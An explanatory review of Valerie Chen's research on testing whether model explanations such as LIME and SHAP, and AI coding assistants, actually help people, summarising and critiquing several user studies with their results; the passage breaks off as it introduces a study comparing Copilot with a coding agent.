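# Valerie Chen on evaluating interpretability methods and coding assistants with real users

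## The argument that explanations should be tested on specific uses

Valerie Chen is a machine learning researcher who did her doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University under Ameet Talwalkar, after a first degree in computer science at Yale. She first studied explanation methods, which produce information about why a model gave an output, and whether that information helps the people who receive it do anything better. She later applied a similar test to AI tools for programmers. These include copilots, which offer completions or chat while the programmer controls each step, and coding agents, which plan, edit files and run code on their own after an instruction. On her homepage in June 2026, Chen described herself as a final-year PhD student who also spent time at OpenHands, the developer of an open-source coding agent, working with Graham Neubig. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University*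 (2026), a list on the website ODBMS.org, includes her thesis, "Designing AI Systems for Human-AI Collaboration". She wrote nearly all of her published work with co-authors.

### What an explanation method produces

A typical model takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and years in their current job, and returns a prediction. Large models combine the features in ways that nobody can follow by inspection, so researchers have developed many methods for extracting something readable from them. Two of these, LIME and SHAP, come up constantly in Chen's work. LIME, from 2016, fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the complex model's behaviour near one input. It generates variations on that input, collects the complex model's prediction for each, and fits the simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. SHAP, from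 2017, divides a prediction among the input features using a rule from game theory. Roughly, it reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, records how much the expected prediction changes as each becomes known, and averages those changes for each feature.

In an invented example, a lending model scores applicants between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.60, and one applicant gets 0.30. For that applicant, SHAP might attribute −0.20 to debt, −0.15 to income and +0.05 to years in job. These add up to −0.30, the difference between the applicant's score and the average, as the rule guarantees. LIME would give a set of slopes that hold only for similar applicants, such as a rise of 0.004 in the score for each additional $1,000 of income.

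Both outputs are tidy, but it isn't obvious how anyone should use them. The applicant wants to know how to get a loan next time, and the engineer wants to know whether the model is broken.

### Narrow objectives and vague goals

*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving From Mythos to Diagnostics* (2021) starts from that mismatch. Chen and Jeffrey Li of the University of Washington are its equal first authors, with Joon Sik Kim, Gregory Plumb and Talwalkar as co-authors. A plainer version, titled *Interpretable Machine Learning*, ran in the magazine *acmqueue* at the end of 2021 and later in *Communications of the ACM*.

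The paper argues that researchers design explanation methods to meet narrow criteria, such as how closely a fitted line matches the model near one input, or whether a set of scores obeys certain axioms. They then present the methods as aids to "trust" or "debugging". These claims are too broad to check, because "debugging" covers many separate problems in many settings, and a method that exposes one sort of bug may not help with another.

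Chen and her co-authors propose a more modest aim for explanation methods, which they call an "important, if less grandiose, goal". They compare these methods to medical tools. An X-ray helps a doctor find a fracture and a heart-rate monitor helps with an irregular rhythm, and both are useful even though neither lets the doctor "understand" a patient's health in general. They argue that an explanation method should likewise have a known purpose and some guidance on when to use it, as error bars and outlier tests do in statistics. Until someone has tested a method for a specific use, they consider it only a *potential* diagnostic.

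Chen and her co-authors organise the testing with a taxonomy that has methods at one end and uses at the other. The methods side has four kinds of explanation, each with a local version (about one input) and a global version (about a whole region of inputs), which makes eight clusters. Each cluster goes with a class of technical objectives. A researcher must fix some details before scoring a method against such an objective, and the score is then a proxy metric, a number that stands in for the quality people care about.

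| Kind of method | What the user gets | What the researcher has to fix first | Usual proxy metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (SHAP) | How much the presence or absence of each feature matters to the prediction | The meaning of "importance", and a baseline input for comparison | How far the prediction moves when one perturbs the features with high scores |
| Counterfactual | A low-cost change to the input that would produce a different prediction | The measure of cost | How often the change really alters the prediction |
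| Approximation (LIME) | A simple function that mimics the model in some region | The region, and the type of simple function | Accuracy near the input (local), or the number of data points covered (global) |
| Sample importance | The training examples that most influenced the prediction or the model | Varies from method to method | Success at finding corrupted training data in simulated tests |

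The details in the third column matter more than they seem to. The lending example used the average applicant as the baseline. If the engineer had compared the applicant with a typical successful one instead, every SHAP number could have changed, even with the same model and applicant.

The other end of the taxonomy holds the goals people usually cite: debugging, trust, recourse for someone the model has turned down, joint decisions by people and AI, and scientific discovery. Chen and her coauthors want teams to break these into target use cases, meaning real problems specified narrowly enough to test whether an explanation helps with them. The magazine version gives three examples. A local feature attribution might help an engineer check whether an image model relies on one object to detect another. A bank's client who wants to know what to change after a refusal needs a local counterfactual.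 A biologist checking whether the differences between clusters of cells match known cell types needs a global counterfactual. The published diagram shows a cloud with question marks in it between methods and uses, because Chen's team saw few established links between the two in 2021.

### The tennis racket

A team fills in the cloud one link at a time by defining the problem, selecting methods, and evaluating them. The paper follows one imaginary team through all three steps.

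A data scientist wants to debug a model that detects objects in photographs. She discusses her data, her pipeline and the expertise available to her with an explanation researcher, in a conversation that Chen and her coauthors call the "consumer-researcher handshake". She suspects that the model reports a tennis racket whenever there is a person in the picture, whether or not the racket affects the output. They therefore narrow "debugging" to detecting spurious correlations, and then to detecting reliance on an object that tends to appear with the target. They exclude objects that tend not to appear with the target and treat them as a different problem, since pictures with both would be rare and it would be harder to tell whether the output depends on the second object.

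To select a method, she first checks whether she needs an explanation at all. The paper cites a 2020 study by Bansal and colleagues in which showing people the model's confidence compared well with dedicated explanations. If ordinary tools fail, the team goes through the clusters of methods. They reject approximation because a simple function of pixel values is unlikely to stay accurate or meaningful as the pixels vary. They choose feature attribution because highlighting the important regions of an image should show whether the model depends on the racket or the player.

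The team then proposes, oddly, a counterfactual method. It finds the super-pixels (patches of neighbouring pixels) that would have to change for the prediction to flip from "tennis racket" to "no tennis racket". The team colours in those patches and treats the result as a map of importance. Chen and colleagues call using a method from one cluster for the objective of another "cross-cluster adaptation". They consider it common and sometimes helpful, but researchers should state the assumption it relies on, which here is that the patches that change most also matter most. For comparison, the team picks Grad-CAM, an established attribution method that produces a similar map.

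Evaluation has three stages, each requiring more resources than the last. The team first checks each method against its own technical objective, such as whether the counterfactual method correctly identifies the effect of removing a patch. It then runs a simulation, building some datasets in which two objects artificially go together and others in which they do not, so that it can verify which models have learned the shortcut. It scores each explanation by how much weight falls on the spurious object and measures how well the scores match whether the model learned the shortcut. Finally, the team runs a user study, which compares how well people do a task under different conditions. Data scientists receive several models, with explanations from one method or the other, and try to pick out the models that use the shortcut. If a method helps them succeed, the team has connected it to the target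 use case.

The simulation is mainly useful for explaining poor results in the user study. If the maps separate good models from bad ones in simulation but the data scientists still guess wrong, the problem is how people read the maps. If the simulation fails too, the problem is more likely the method. Chen later developed this stage into a separate evaluation technique. The racket example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no datasets or participants and doesn't identify a best method.

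### Why faithfulness does not imply usefulness

The order of those stages depends on a distinction between faithfulness and usefulness that recurs throughout Chen's later work. Faithfulness is how well an explanation meets its own technical objective in describing the model, while usefulness is how much it improves a person's performance on a target use case. Chen and colleagues complain that researchers often measure faithfulness and then claim that their explanations are useful.

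One problem with faithfulness scores is that they come from proxy metrics, and a method designed around a proxy will usually do well on it. A less visible problem is that the scores don't measure how easy an explanation is to understand. A generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, may match a complex model more closely than a straight line does, and so score higher on faithfulness, but be much harder to understand.

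The larger part of the argument is that a person has to interpret the explanation. Their conclusions depend on what they already know, how the explanation is laid out, and what instructions come with it. Suppose the team's map correctly highlights the racket and the player's forearm, because changing either patch flips the prediction. One data scientist will conclude that the model detects rackets and another that it detects arms, even though the map is equally faithful for both. How people get from an explanation to a judgement "remains murky", in the authors' words, and studying it requires tests with people.

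Chen and her coauthors still consider faithfulness useful as a first check before a more expensive user study. They add that if a proxy correlates with success on a target use case, later teams can rely on it with more confidence.

SHAP values can be accurate and still mislead people who read them as the coefficients of a local linear model. On that reading, a value of −0.20 for debt would indicate how the score responds when debt changes. Chen and colleagues warn that SHAP does not guarantee this, because its values satisfy different conditions and may depend on comparisons with inputs far from the one being explained.

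Even in the simple case of a linear model whose features vary independently, a feature's SHAP value is not the same as its coefficient. The SHAP value is w × (x − m), where w is the coefficient, x is the applicant's value and m is the average value. For an applicant with exactly average income, x − m is zero, so the SHAP value for income is zero however large w is. Anyone who read that zero as a coefficient would wrongly conclude that income makes no difference to the model's output.

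Misreading a SHAP value as a slope can cost someone money when the model is not linear. If the lending score drops once debt passes $20,000 and stays flat after that, the slope is zero for an applicant who owes $50,000. SHAP can assign that applicant's debt −0.20 because many applicants in the comparison owe less than $20,000. A loan officer who read −0.20 as a slope would advise the applicant to pay off a few thousand dollars, which would not change the score.

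The paper also describes the reverse mistake. Some saliency maps colour each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the prediction changes as that pixel changes very slightly. The gradient gives a linear approximation of the model for tiny changes to the image, but people use the maps to see which parts of an image matter most. A pixel can have a gradient near zero and still belong to an object whose complete removal would overturn the prediction.

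Chen's work on programming tools relies on a similar distinction. A static benchmark scores a model on a fixed set of problems with no person involved, so a high score doesn't show whether a programmer gets more done with the model. The position paper *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026), on which Chen is fifth of 13 authors, criticizes the field for treating benchmark difficulty as a proxy for practical value.

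### Earlier critics, and the objection from science

Others had already made much of this complaint by 2021, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Zachary Lipton had pointed out that researchers gave very different motives for interpretability and that their methods did not always fit those motives. The word "mythos" in the paper's subtitle comes from his 2018 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubted that interpretability was a clear or useful unifying concept and wanted attention on the end goals. Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and to use models that are interpretable by design. Chen and colleagues also use the terms for evaluation that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had introduced in 2017: "functionally grounded" tests involve no people, "human-grounded" tests put people on simplified tasks,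 and "application-grounded" tests put people on the actual task.

Chen and her co-authors mostly add procedure. They accept the charge that explanations offer mere "facts" (Krishnan) or "summary statistics" (Rudin) about a model, but reply that a summary statistic is worth having once someone has established what it is good for. They apply the same standard to Rudin's preferred models. They write that whether an explanation comes from the model's design or from a method applied afterwards should not affect how one evaluates it, so even when a model is simple enough to read, someone still has to show that reading it helps. This seems right, and it is probably the paper's sharpest point. The rest of the contribution is a framework and a set of instructions, and by their own account the middle of the framework has yet to be filled in.

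The most serious objection is that understanding a model can be worth having even when no user study shows a gain. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) provides material for this objection, though it appeared two years before Chen's paper and was not a response to it. It defines the field as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data, and says such knowledge has found uses in its own right in medicine, policy-making and science. One of its examples comes from genomics, where a dataset may have thousands or even millions of features. Methods that force most of a model's parameters to zero reduce the possible interactions to a number that statisticians and biologists can discuss, and from these they choose candidates for further experiments. The result is a hypothesis to be tested in the laboratory, and it would be strange to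 reject it because users in a study did not perform better at some task.

Murdoch and colleagues also mention auditing a model's predictions, for example for fairness, where they think "descriptive accuracy" can matter more than predictive accuracy. They define descriptive accuracy as the degree to which an interpretation objectively captures what the model has learned, which is close to Chen's faithfulness.

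Chen's position holds up well for auditing. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model relies on race is asking a very narrow question. Researchers can train some models that rely on race and some that don't, give them to auditors with explanations, and count the correct verdicts, as in the tennis racket example. An auditor who misreads a faithful explanation can still reach the wrong verdict.

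Chen's argument is harder to apply to discovery, because a biologist who does not yet know what the data contain cannot specify a use case to test against. Her own biology example shows this limit, since it checks clusters against cell types that are already known. For new findings, the sensible check is the one Murdoch and colleagues recommend when accuracy is in doubt, which is external validation such as a further experiment. Explanations therefore still need a test outside the method's own objective, but that test need not be a user study, at least in exploratory science.

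The two camps are closer than this suggests. Murdoch and colleagues also hold that an interpretation must be relevant as well as accurate, meaning that it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. A patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each need a different interpretation of the same model. But their definition doesn't include a way to measure insight. A biologist may be able to test it with the next experiment. A fraud analyst or a data scientist has to make a decision with the explanation on the screen, and it is hard to see how to measure insight there except by comparing decisions made with and without the explanation.

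## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Fraud analysts suit this kind of test because they make similar decisions all day and the merchant later learns which orders were fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) compared analysts' decisions with and without explanations on real orders from a large online merchant. Chen is fourth of the nine authors, who worked at Carnegie Mellon and at Feedzai, a Portuguese company whose software detects payment fraud.

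### Fraud analysts and the model's score

The merchant's model gives each order a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and rejects those above 617, and analysts review the ones in between. They can approve an order, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague.

Three professional analysts reviewed 500 past orders in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the transaction data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. The next three conditions added an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, another method for such models. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The last two conditions were placebos, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant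 ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

The main measure was Percent Dollar Regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the paper's settings, declining a genuine $100 order costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing $300 of future business. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the merchant loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud.

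The table sets the results beside those of an earlier experiment in the same setting, by Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Seconds per order, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Plus SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
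| Plus TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| Plus LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Plus random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| Plus irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

In 2022 the score saved the analysts 28 seconds per order. Each escalation counted as ten extra minutes, so most of the saving came from analysts escalating 2.2% of orders instead of 5.9%. None of the explanations improved revenue or accuracy over the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Random features did about as well as real explanations. The analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 24% with the score alone, but they escalated just as often.

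Three analysts is a very small group, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, with explanations last. If practice had any effect, it should have favoured the explanations, so the lack of a gain is a little more convincing.

In the 2021 experiment, which used the same three analysts and methods, the score lowered accuracy by 11 points, and explanations seemed to recover most of that loss. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the recovery as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it was not. The two studies therefore disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues imply. They clearly differ on the effect of the score, which lowered accuracy in 2021 and raised it in 2022.

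Half the orders in the first study's sample were fraudulent, while the second study kept the real rate of 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect little fraud may do badly on a half-fraudulent sample. The second study also added the option to escalate, the placebos and the revenue measure, and it raised the number of orders per condition from 200 or 300 to 500. Because the team made all these changes together, nobody can say which one reversed the result.

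The revenue measure matters a lot at the real fraud rate, because accuracy alone would favor approving every order. An analyst who did that would be 85% accurate, better than analysts in any condition in the table. But if fraudulent and genuine orders had the same average value, that analyst would lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than in any condition.

The earlier paper also gives a reason to doubt LIME in this setting. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them. Because the explanations hardly changed from order to order, an analyst could learn little from them.

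### Highlights for matching documents

*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023), led by Joon Sik Kim with Chen as second of five authors, found that a popular explanation method could make decisions worse. The matching task came from academic peer review, where organisers match each submitted paper to a reviewer with the right expertise. A model ranks the candidates by an affinity score, which measures how similar their past work is to the paper.

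Real organisers are hard to recruit, so the team used a proxy task and proxy users. For each question, participants had three minutes to read a short news summary and pick which of three articles it came from. The analysis covers 271 people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Twelve of their 16 questions were hard because the articles shared a topic and differed only in small details. On those questions, the article with the highest affinity score was the right one a third of the time, no better than a random pick.

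Everyone saw the affinity scores, and four of the five groups also saw highlights in the articles. SHAP marked the words that had raised or lowered the score. BERTSum, a summarisation method, marked three key sentences. The team built the other two methods for this task. Both marked the sentences most similar to each sentence of the summary, one by wording and the other, called Semantic, by meaning.

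On the hard questions, the control group got 46.6% right. The SHAP group (35.2%) and the BERTSum group (36.7%) did significantly worse, while the Semantic group (58.6%) did significantly better. The Semantic group was also faster, taking 33 seconds per question compared with 42 for the control group. The SHAP group was faster than the control group too.

One question shows what probably went wrong. The summary described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and the detail that identified the right article was that rivers had risen. SHAP and BERTSum did not visibly highlight that detail, but both of the team's own methods did. SHAP explains why the model gave its score, but on hard questions the score was a poor guide to the answer, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of it would have been little help.

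Most participants in every group that saw highlights said the highlights were helpful, including in the two groups that did worse. Chen and Talwalkar call these users "more confident" in a blog post on this work, *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), but the study asked about helpfulness and did not measure confidence.

The task favored the team's own methods, so their success is somewhat weaker evidence that they would help match reviewers to papers. When a summary fitted more than one article, the researchers added a detail found only in the right one, which suits a method that searches for matching sentences. A reviewer's expertise may not appear as a sentence that resembles the submitted paper.

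Chen and Talwalkar conclude from the fraud and matching studies that existing explanation methods "are not useful for decision-making". They recommend that researchers build tools for particular tasks, and these tools may show people something about the data instead of the model. The recommendation is reasonable, but two studies, one with three analysts and the other with a proxy task, are too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Chen's own experiments on simulated users, in which ordinary LIME and SHAP each helped people a lot with one task but not with another.

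### SimEvals, or testing with a simulated participant

User studies are expensive, so researchers usually test a few well-known methods and ignore the rest. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), Chen, Johnson and colleagues proposed SimEvals, a cheap way to screen methods before running a user study. A trained model takes the participant's place and is given the same information.

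One of their tasks was to answer a counterfactual question about whether the model's prediction would increase if a given feature of the input increased. The researcher first builds a set of observations, each of which pairs what a participant would see (the input, the model's prediction and an explanation) with the correct answer. The observations cover many models so that the stand-in for the participant can't memorise how one of them behaves.

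Next, the researcher trains the stand-in, which the paper calls an agent, to predict the correct answer from the observation, then scores it on new observations. The researcher repeats this with each of the other explanations and with no explanation. If the agent does much better with one explanation, that explanation contains information relevant to the question.

In the second task, the agent had to judge whether a model's training data contained a bug that replaced the true age of 10% of the people earning over $50,000 with the average age, 38. To compare the agents with people, the team ran both tasks on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk with 20 participants per condition. Each person answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions. The table shows test accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals for the people. GAM stands for generalized additive model.

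| Explanation | Counterfactual, agent | Counterfactual, people | Data bug, agent | Data bug, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

LIME gives slopes, which are almost direct answers to the counterfactual question. With LIME, the agent reached 92.9% accuracy after only four training examples. SHAP values are not slopes, and people who saw them did no better than guessing. They may even have done worse, since their whole confidence interval is below 50%, as would happen if some of them read a positive SHAP value as a positive slope. But the difference between SHAP and no explanation was not statistically significant.

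The order reverses for the data bug. The team showed participants scatter plots that combined the explanations for 1,000 inputs. A model trained on the faulty data plausibly gives age 38 an odd score that stands out in a SHAP plot. A researcher who had run only one of these experiments would have picked the wrong method for the other task. This reversal is probably the best evidence in Chen's work for testing each use separately.

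The agent's score in a SimEval measures how much useful information an explanation contains, but people may not be able to extract it. With LIME, the agent was almost perfect on counterfactual questions, while people averaged 69.4% because many of them worked out how to use the explanation but others did not. People may also not show the same small differences that agents do. The agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation (64.9% against 60.3%), while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues recommend relying only on statistically significant differences between agents, and they present SimEvals as a filter before a user study.

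Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried the filter on the Feedzai data in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*. Ada Martin led the work as an intern at Feedzai, and Chen was the second of four authors. The team trained an agent for each condition on 1,000 orders and tested it on 500. Agents lost 7.1% of revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with the score alone. The differences were not significant, which matches the result with real analysts.

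Martin and colleagues call this initial evidence in favour of SimEvals. The evidence is weak, because two imprecise tests can easily both find no difference. The 90% interval for the agent with the score alone ran from 4.7% to 12.7%, and the interval for the analysts ran from 6.8% to 11.2%, so either test could have missed a useful gain. On individual orders, the agents predicted the analysts' decisions about as well as the fraud model's score did.

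*CoAX* (2026), a later project, tries to bring human reasoning into the simulation. It compares real participants with ordinary machine-learning stand-ins and with a cognitive model of how people understand explanations. In its user study, people who had practised with explanations predicted a model's output better than people who had never seen any, even after the researchers took the explanations away.

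### When people override the model

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, most of whom knew machine learning well, to think aloud while making decisions with a model's help. Their comments could show why someone follows a model that is wrong, which accuracy figures don't. Chen led the study, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, with three co-authors from Microsoft Research.

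Half of the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, using details such as age, occupation and education. The other half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Everyone judged 16 cases without help and then saw the same cases again with the model's prediction. Eight of them also had a LIME explanation. The other eight had the two most similar cases from the training data, along with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The researchers deliberately included many of the model's mistakes, so the model was right on only 62.5% of the cases.

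| Average accuracy | Alone | With LIME | With similar examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition that led people to override the model. Some had a strong sense of the right answer, like the participant who knew that truck drivers can earn a lot and ignored a prediction that contradicted this. Others had views about particular features and noticed when an explanation gave one too much weight. The third kind was a sense of when the model was unreliable. The similar examples helped most with this, because people could see that the model had been wrong on both.

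People overrelied on the model mainly when their own intuition was weak. In the income task, participants using LIME made 14 decisions where the model was wrong and they had been right on their own. They switched to the wrong answer in eight, and in five of those eight they said they were unsure and deferred to the model. In the profession task, participants kept their correct answer in 7 of 17 such cases with LIME and in 15 of 20 with examples. Coloured words seem to have made overreliance worse, as one participant described scanning the colours instead of reading the biography.

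LIME did have an advantage when the model was right and the person had started out wrong. In the profession task, people corrected themselves in 72.2% of these cases with LIME and 58.3% with examples. Relying more on the model helps or hurts depending on how often the model is right, and here it was wrong unusually often.

The paper describes its statistics as exploratory, which is fair with 26 participants. A bigger problem is that nobody saw the model's prediction without an explanation, so the study can't show whether LIME caused the overreliance or whether the prediction alone would have done the same. The comparison between LIME and examples is sounder, although the examples also gave people extra evidence about the task by showing the true answers for similar cases. Participants did more than copy those answers, since copying would have scored only 63% on income and 60% on profession.

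### Results from other research groups

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks, found that the average benefit of explanations was close to zero. A model's predictions plus explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. Compared with predictions alone, which is the fairer test of an explanation, the gain was 0.09 standard deviations, based on 7,706 participants. This means the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people given only predictions. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

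Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation either. The gain was 0.07 for example-based explanations and 0.11 for feature attributions, so the large advantage of examples in Chen's think-aloud study may not hold elsewhere. Haag's meta-analysis excludes experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, as in the fraud and think-aloud studies, so its evidence is largely separate from Chen's.

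In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report a more favourable result from 420 papers on generative AI. The advantage of working with AI over working alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation. They treat this finding as exploratory because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The comparison is also with people who had no AI, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation added.

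Some experiments find benefits. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts could either make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately and delegated more often and more effectively. Most of the studies above could not have detected this, because their participants had to make every decision themselves.

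*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments and suggests why results vary so much from task to task. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably helped. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations added little because they contained hardly anything people had not already worked out. The fraud result may have a similar cause, since Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model was picking up the same signals as the analysts. The paper recommends a pilot without explanations, so that researchers can see what people miss and choose explanations that supply it.

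## Controlled studies of programmers using AI assistants

Chen's studies of programmers make the same kind of comparison, but they test coding assistants instead of explanations and measure tasks completed or time taken instead of correct decisions. She led or co-led three such experiments, published in 2024 and 2025. The models used are now several generations old, so the scores are mostly out of date, but the study designs and some of the patterns in how people used the tools remain more relevant.

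### Whether a better model helps people more

Earlier experiments usually tested a single assistant, often GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so they couldn't show whether people get more done with a better model. *The RealHumanEval* (2024), by Hussein Mozannar, Chen and eight others, compared seven models. Mozannar and Chen are equal first authors.

The team built a website with a code editor and two kinds of AI support. With autocomplete, a suggestion appears in grey when the programmer stops typing for two seconds, and the tab key accepts it. With chat, the programmer asks questions in a side window and can copy code from the answers. The site logs every suggestion and every copy. The assistant has no access to the task description, so participants have to convey what they want, as programmers do at work.

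The 243 participants, about four-fifths of them students, had 35 minutes to finish as many short tasks as they could. Some tasks were interview-style algorithm puzzles, and others involved reshaping tables of data or editing existing code. Each person stayed in one group throughout. A control group of 39 had no AI and averaged 400 seconds per task. The time column below combines the autocomplete and chat groups for each type of model.

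| Model | Seconds per task, against no AI | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied from |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 | 9% | 29% |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 (p = 0.12) | 5% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | −78 (p = 0.04) | 15% | 35% |
| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 (p = 0.10) | – | – |

Only the time saving with GPT-3.5 was statistically significant, and no group finished significantly more tasks than the control group. Mozannar and colleagues suspect the session was too short for the saved time to lead to more finished tasks.

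The effect of AI support also varied by type of task. It cut the time for data tasks by 26.3% and for editing tasks by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer with it on the algorithm puzzles. Those puzzles came from HumanEval, a static benchmark that researchers were using to rank coding models.

Models with higher benchmark scores tended to save people more time, but the time saved was not proportional to the gain in score. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than CodeLlama-7b, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but people were only 8.3% faster with it. Task times did not differ significantly between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The paper suggests that, past a certain point, higher benchmark scores may bring little practical benefit.

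That may well be right, but these numbers are too imprecise to show it. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.8% gain starts at 2.8%. If the true gain was 2.8%, a proportional gain for GPT-3.5 would be about 12.5%, well inside the interval for the 8.3% figure (−11.2% to 24.6%). The researchers also added the GPT-4o group later, outside the random assignment.

Mozannar and colleagues also examined whether programmers' preferences predict their productivity, and report that the two did not match. People accepted CodeLlama-34b's suggestions least often, even though it seemed to save them about a minute per task and CodeLlama-7b saved them no time. This matters for projects such as Copilot Arena and PULSE, in which Chen later studied tools in everyday use, because a company can count accepted suggestions much more easily than it can time people.

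This conclusion depends heavily on one model. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models was not significant (p = 0.19), and GPT-3.5 came first on both acceptance and time. People may have disliked CodeLlama-34b for its chat answers, which took about ten seconds, twice as long as those of the smaller model or GPT-3.5, and for its autocomplete, which drew the most complaints about ignoring the surrounding code.

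A more promising signal is whether an accepted suggestion is still in the code up to a minute later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b stayed in the code more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which is consistent with the task completion times. Participants' own ratings seem less reliable. They rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although the two groups performed about equally well. Similarly, people in the document-matching study had praised highlights that made their answers worse.

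### An assistant that offers help unasked

Programmers using a chat assistant have to work out what to ask and then fit the answer into their code. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested an assistant that reads the programmer's code and makes suggestions without being asked. Chen led the study, and her five co-authors included Mozannar and Talwalkar.

Much of the design work went into deciding when the assistant should make suggestions. It makes none while the programmer is typing, using the chat or looking at an earlier suggestion. After the programmer has been idle for five seconds, it can offer new suggestions if 20 seconds have passed since the last suggestion or chat message. If the programmer starts typing before the new suggestions arrive, they don't appear. Debugging is the exception, as the assistant responds immediately when the programmer runs code and gets an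 error. Chen's team chose the two time limits after pilot tests with four people.

To decide what to suggest, the team sorted 100 questions that programmers had asked ChatGPT into eight types, such as finding bugs, completing unfinished code and adding tests. Each suggestion appears as a one-sentence summary that the programmer can expand.

The 65 participants, all students, spent 20 minutes with ordinary chat and 20 minutes with one of three versions of the new assistant. All three versions ran on GPT-4o, and the basic one was called Suggest. A second version, Suggest and Preview, added a button that showed how an edit would look in the programmer's own code. The third, Persistent Suggest, waited five seconds between offers instead of 20, showed five suggestions at a time instead of three, and dropped the prompts that guided the model towards particular types of suggestion.

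| Version | Gain in test cases passed, against ordinary chat | Participants who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggest and Preview | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent Suggest | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were significant. Persistent Suggest improved performance about as much as Suggest and Preview, but people found it "distracting" and "annoying", and fewer than half wanted it. An experiment that measured only output would have shown little difference between the two versions, but users might have switched off the persistent one if a company had shipped it.

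Participants also seemed to open more suggestions per task with Persistent Suggest than with Suggest (9.5 against 6.4) and copy fewer of them (2.1 against 3.1), but these differences were not significant. Since the team changed three settings at once, the experiment can't show that timing alone caused the dislike. However, the complaints were mostly about interruptions, which suggests that timing was the cause.

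A bigger weakness is that the ordinary chat used for comparison couldn't see the programmer's code, so some of the gain may come from the extra context rather than the unprompted help. One participant preferred the new assistant because "it had more context". A chat window that could read the code but waited for questions would have been a better control.

### Copilot against a coding agent

Coding agents do much more than suggest edits. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), Chen, Talwalkar and two colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled study of developers working with coding agents. They compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands in April and May 2025. Chen was the lead author.

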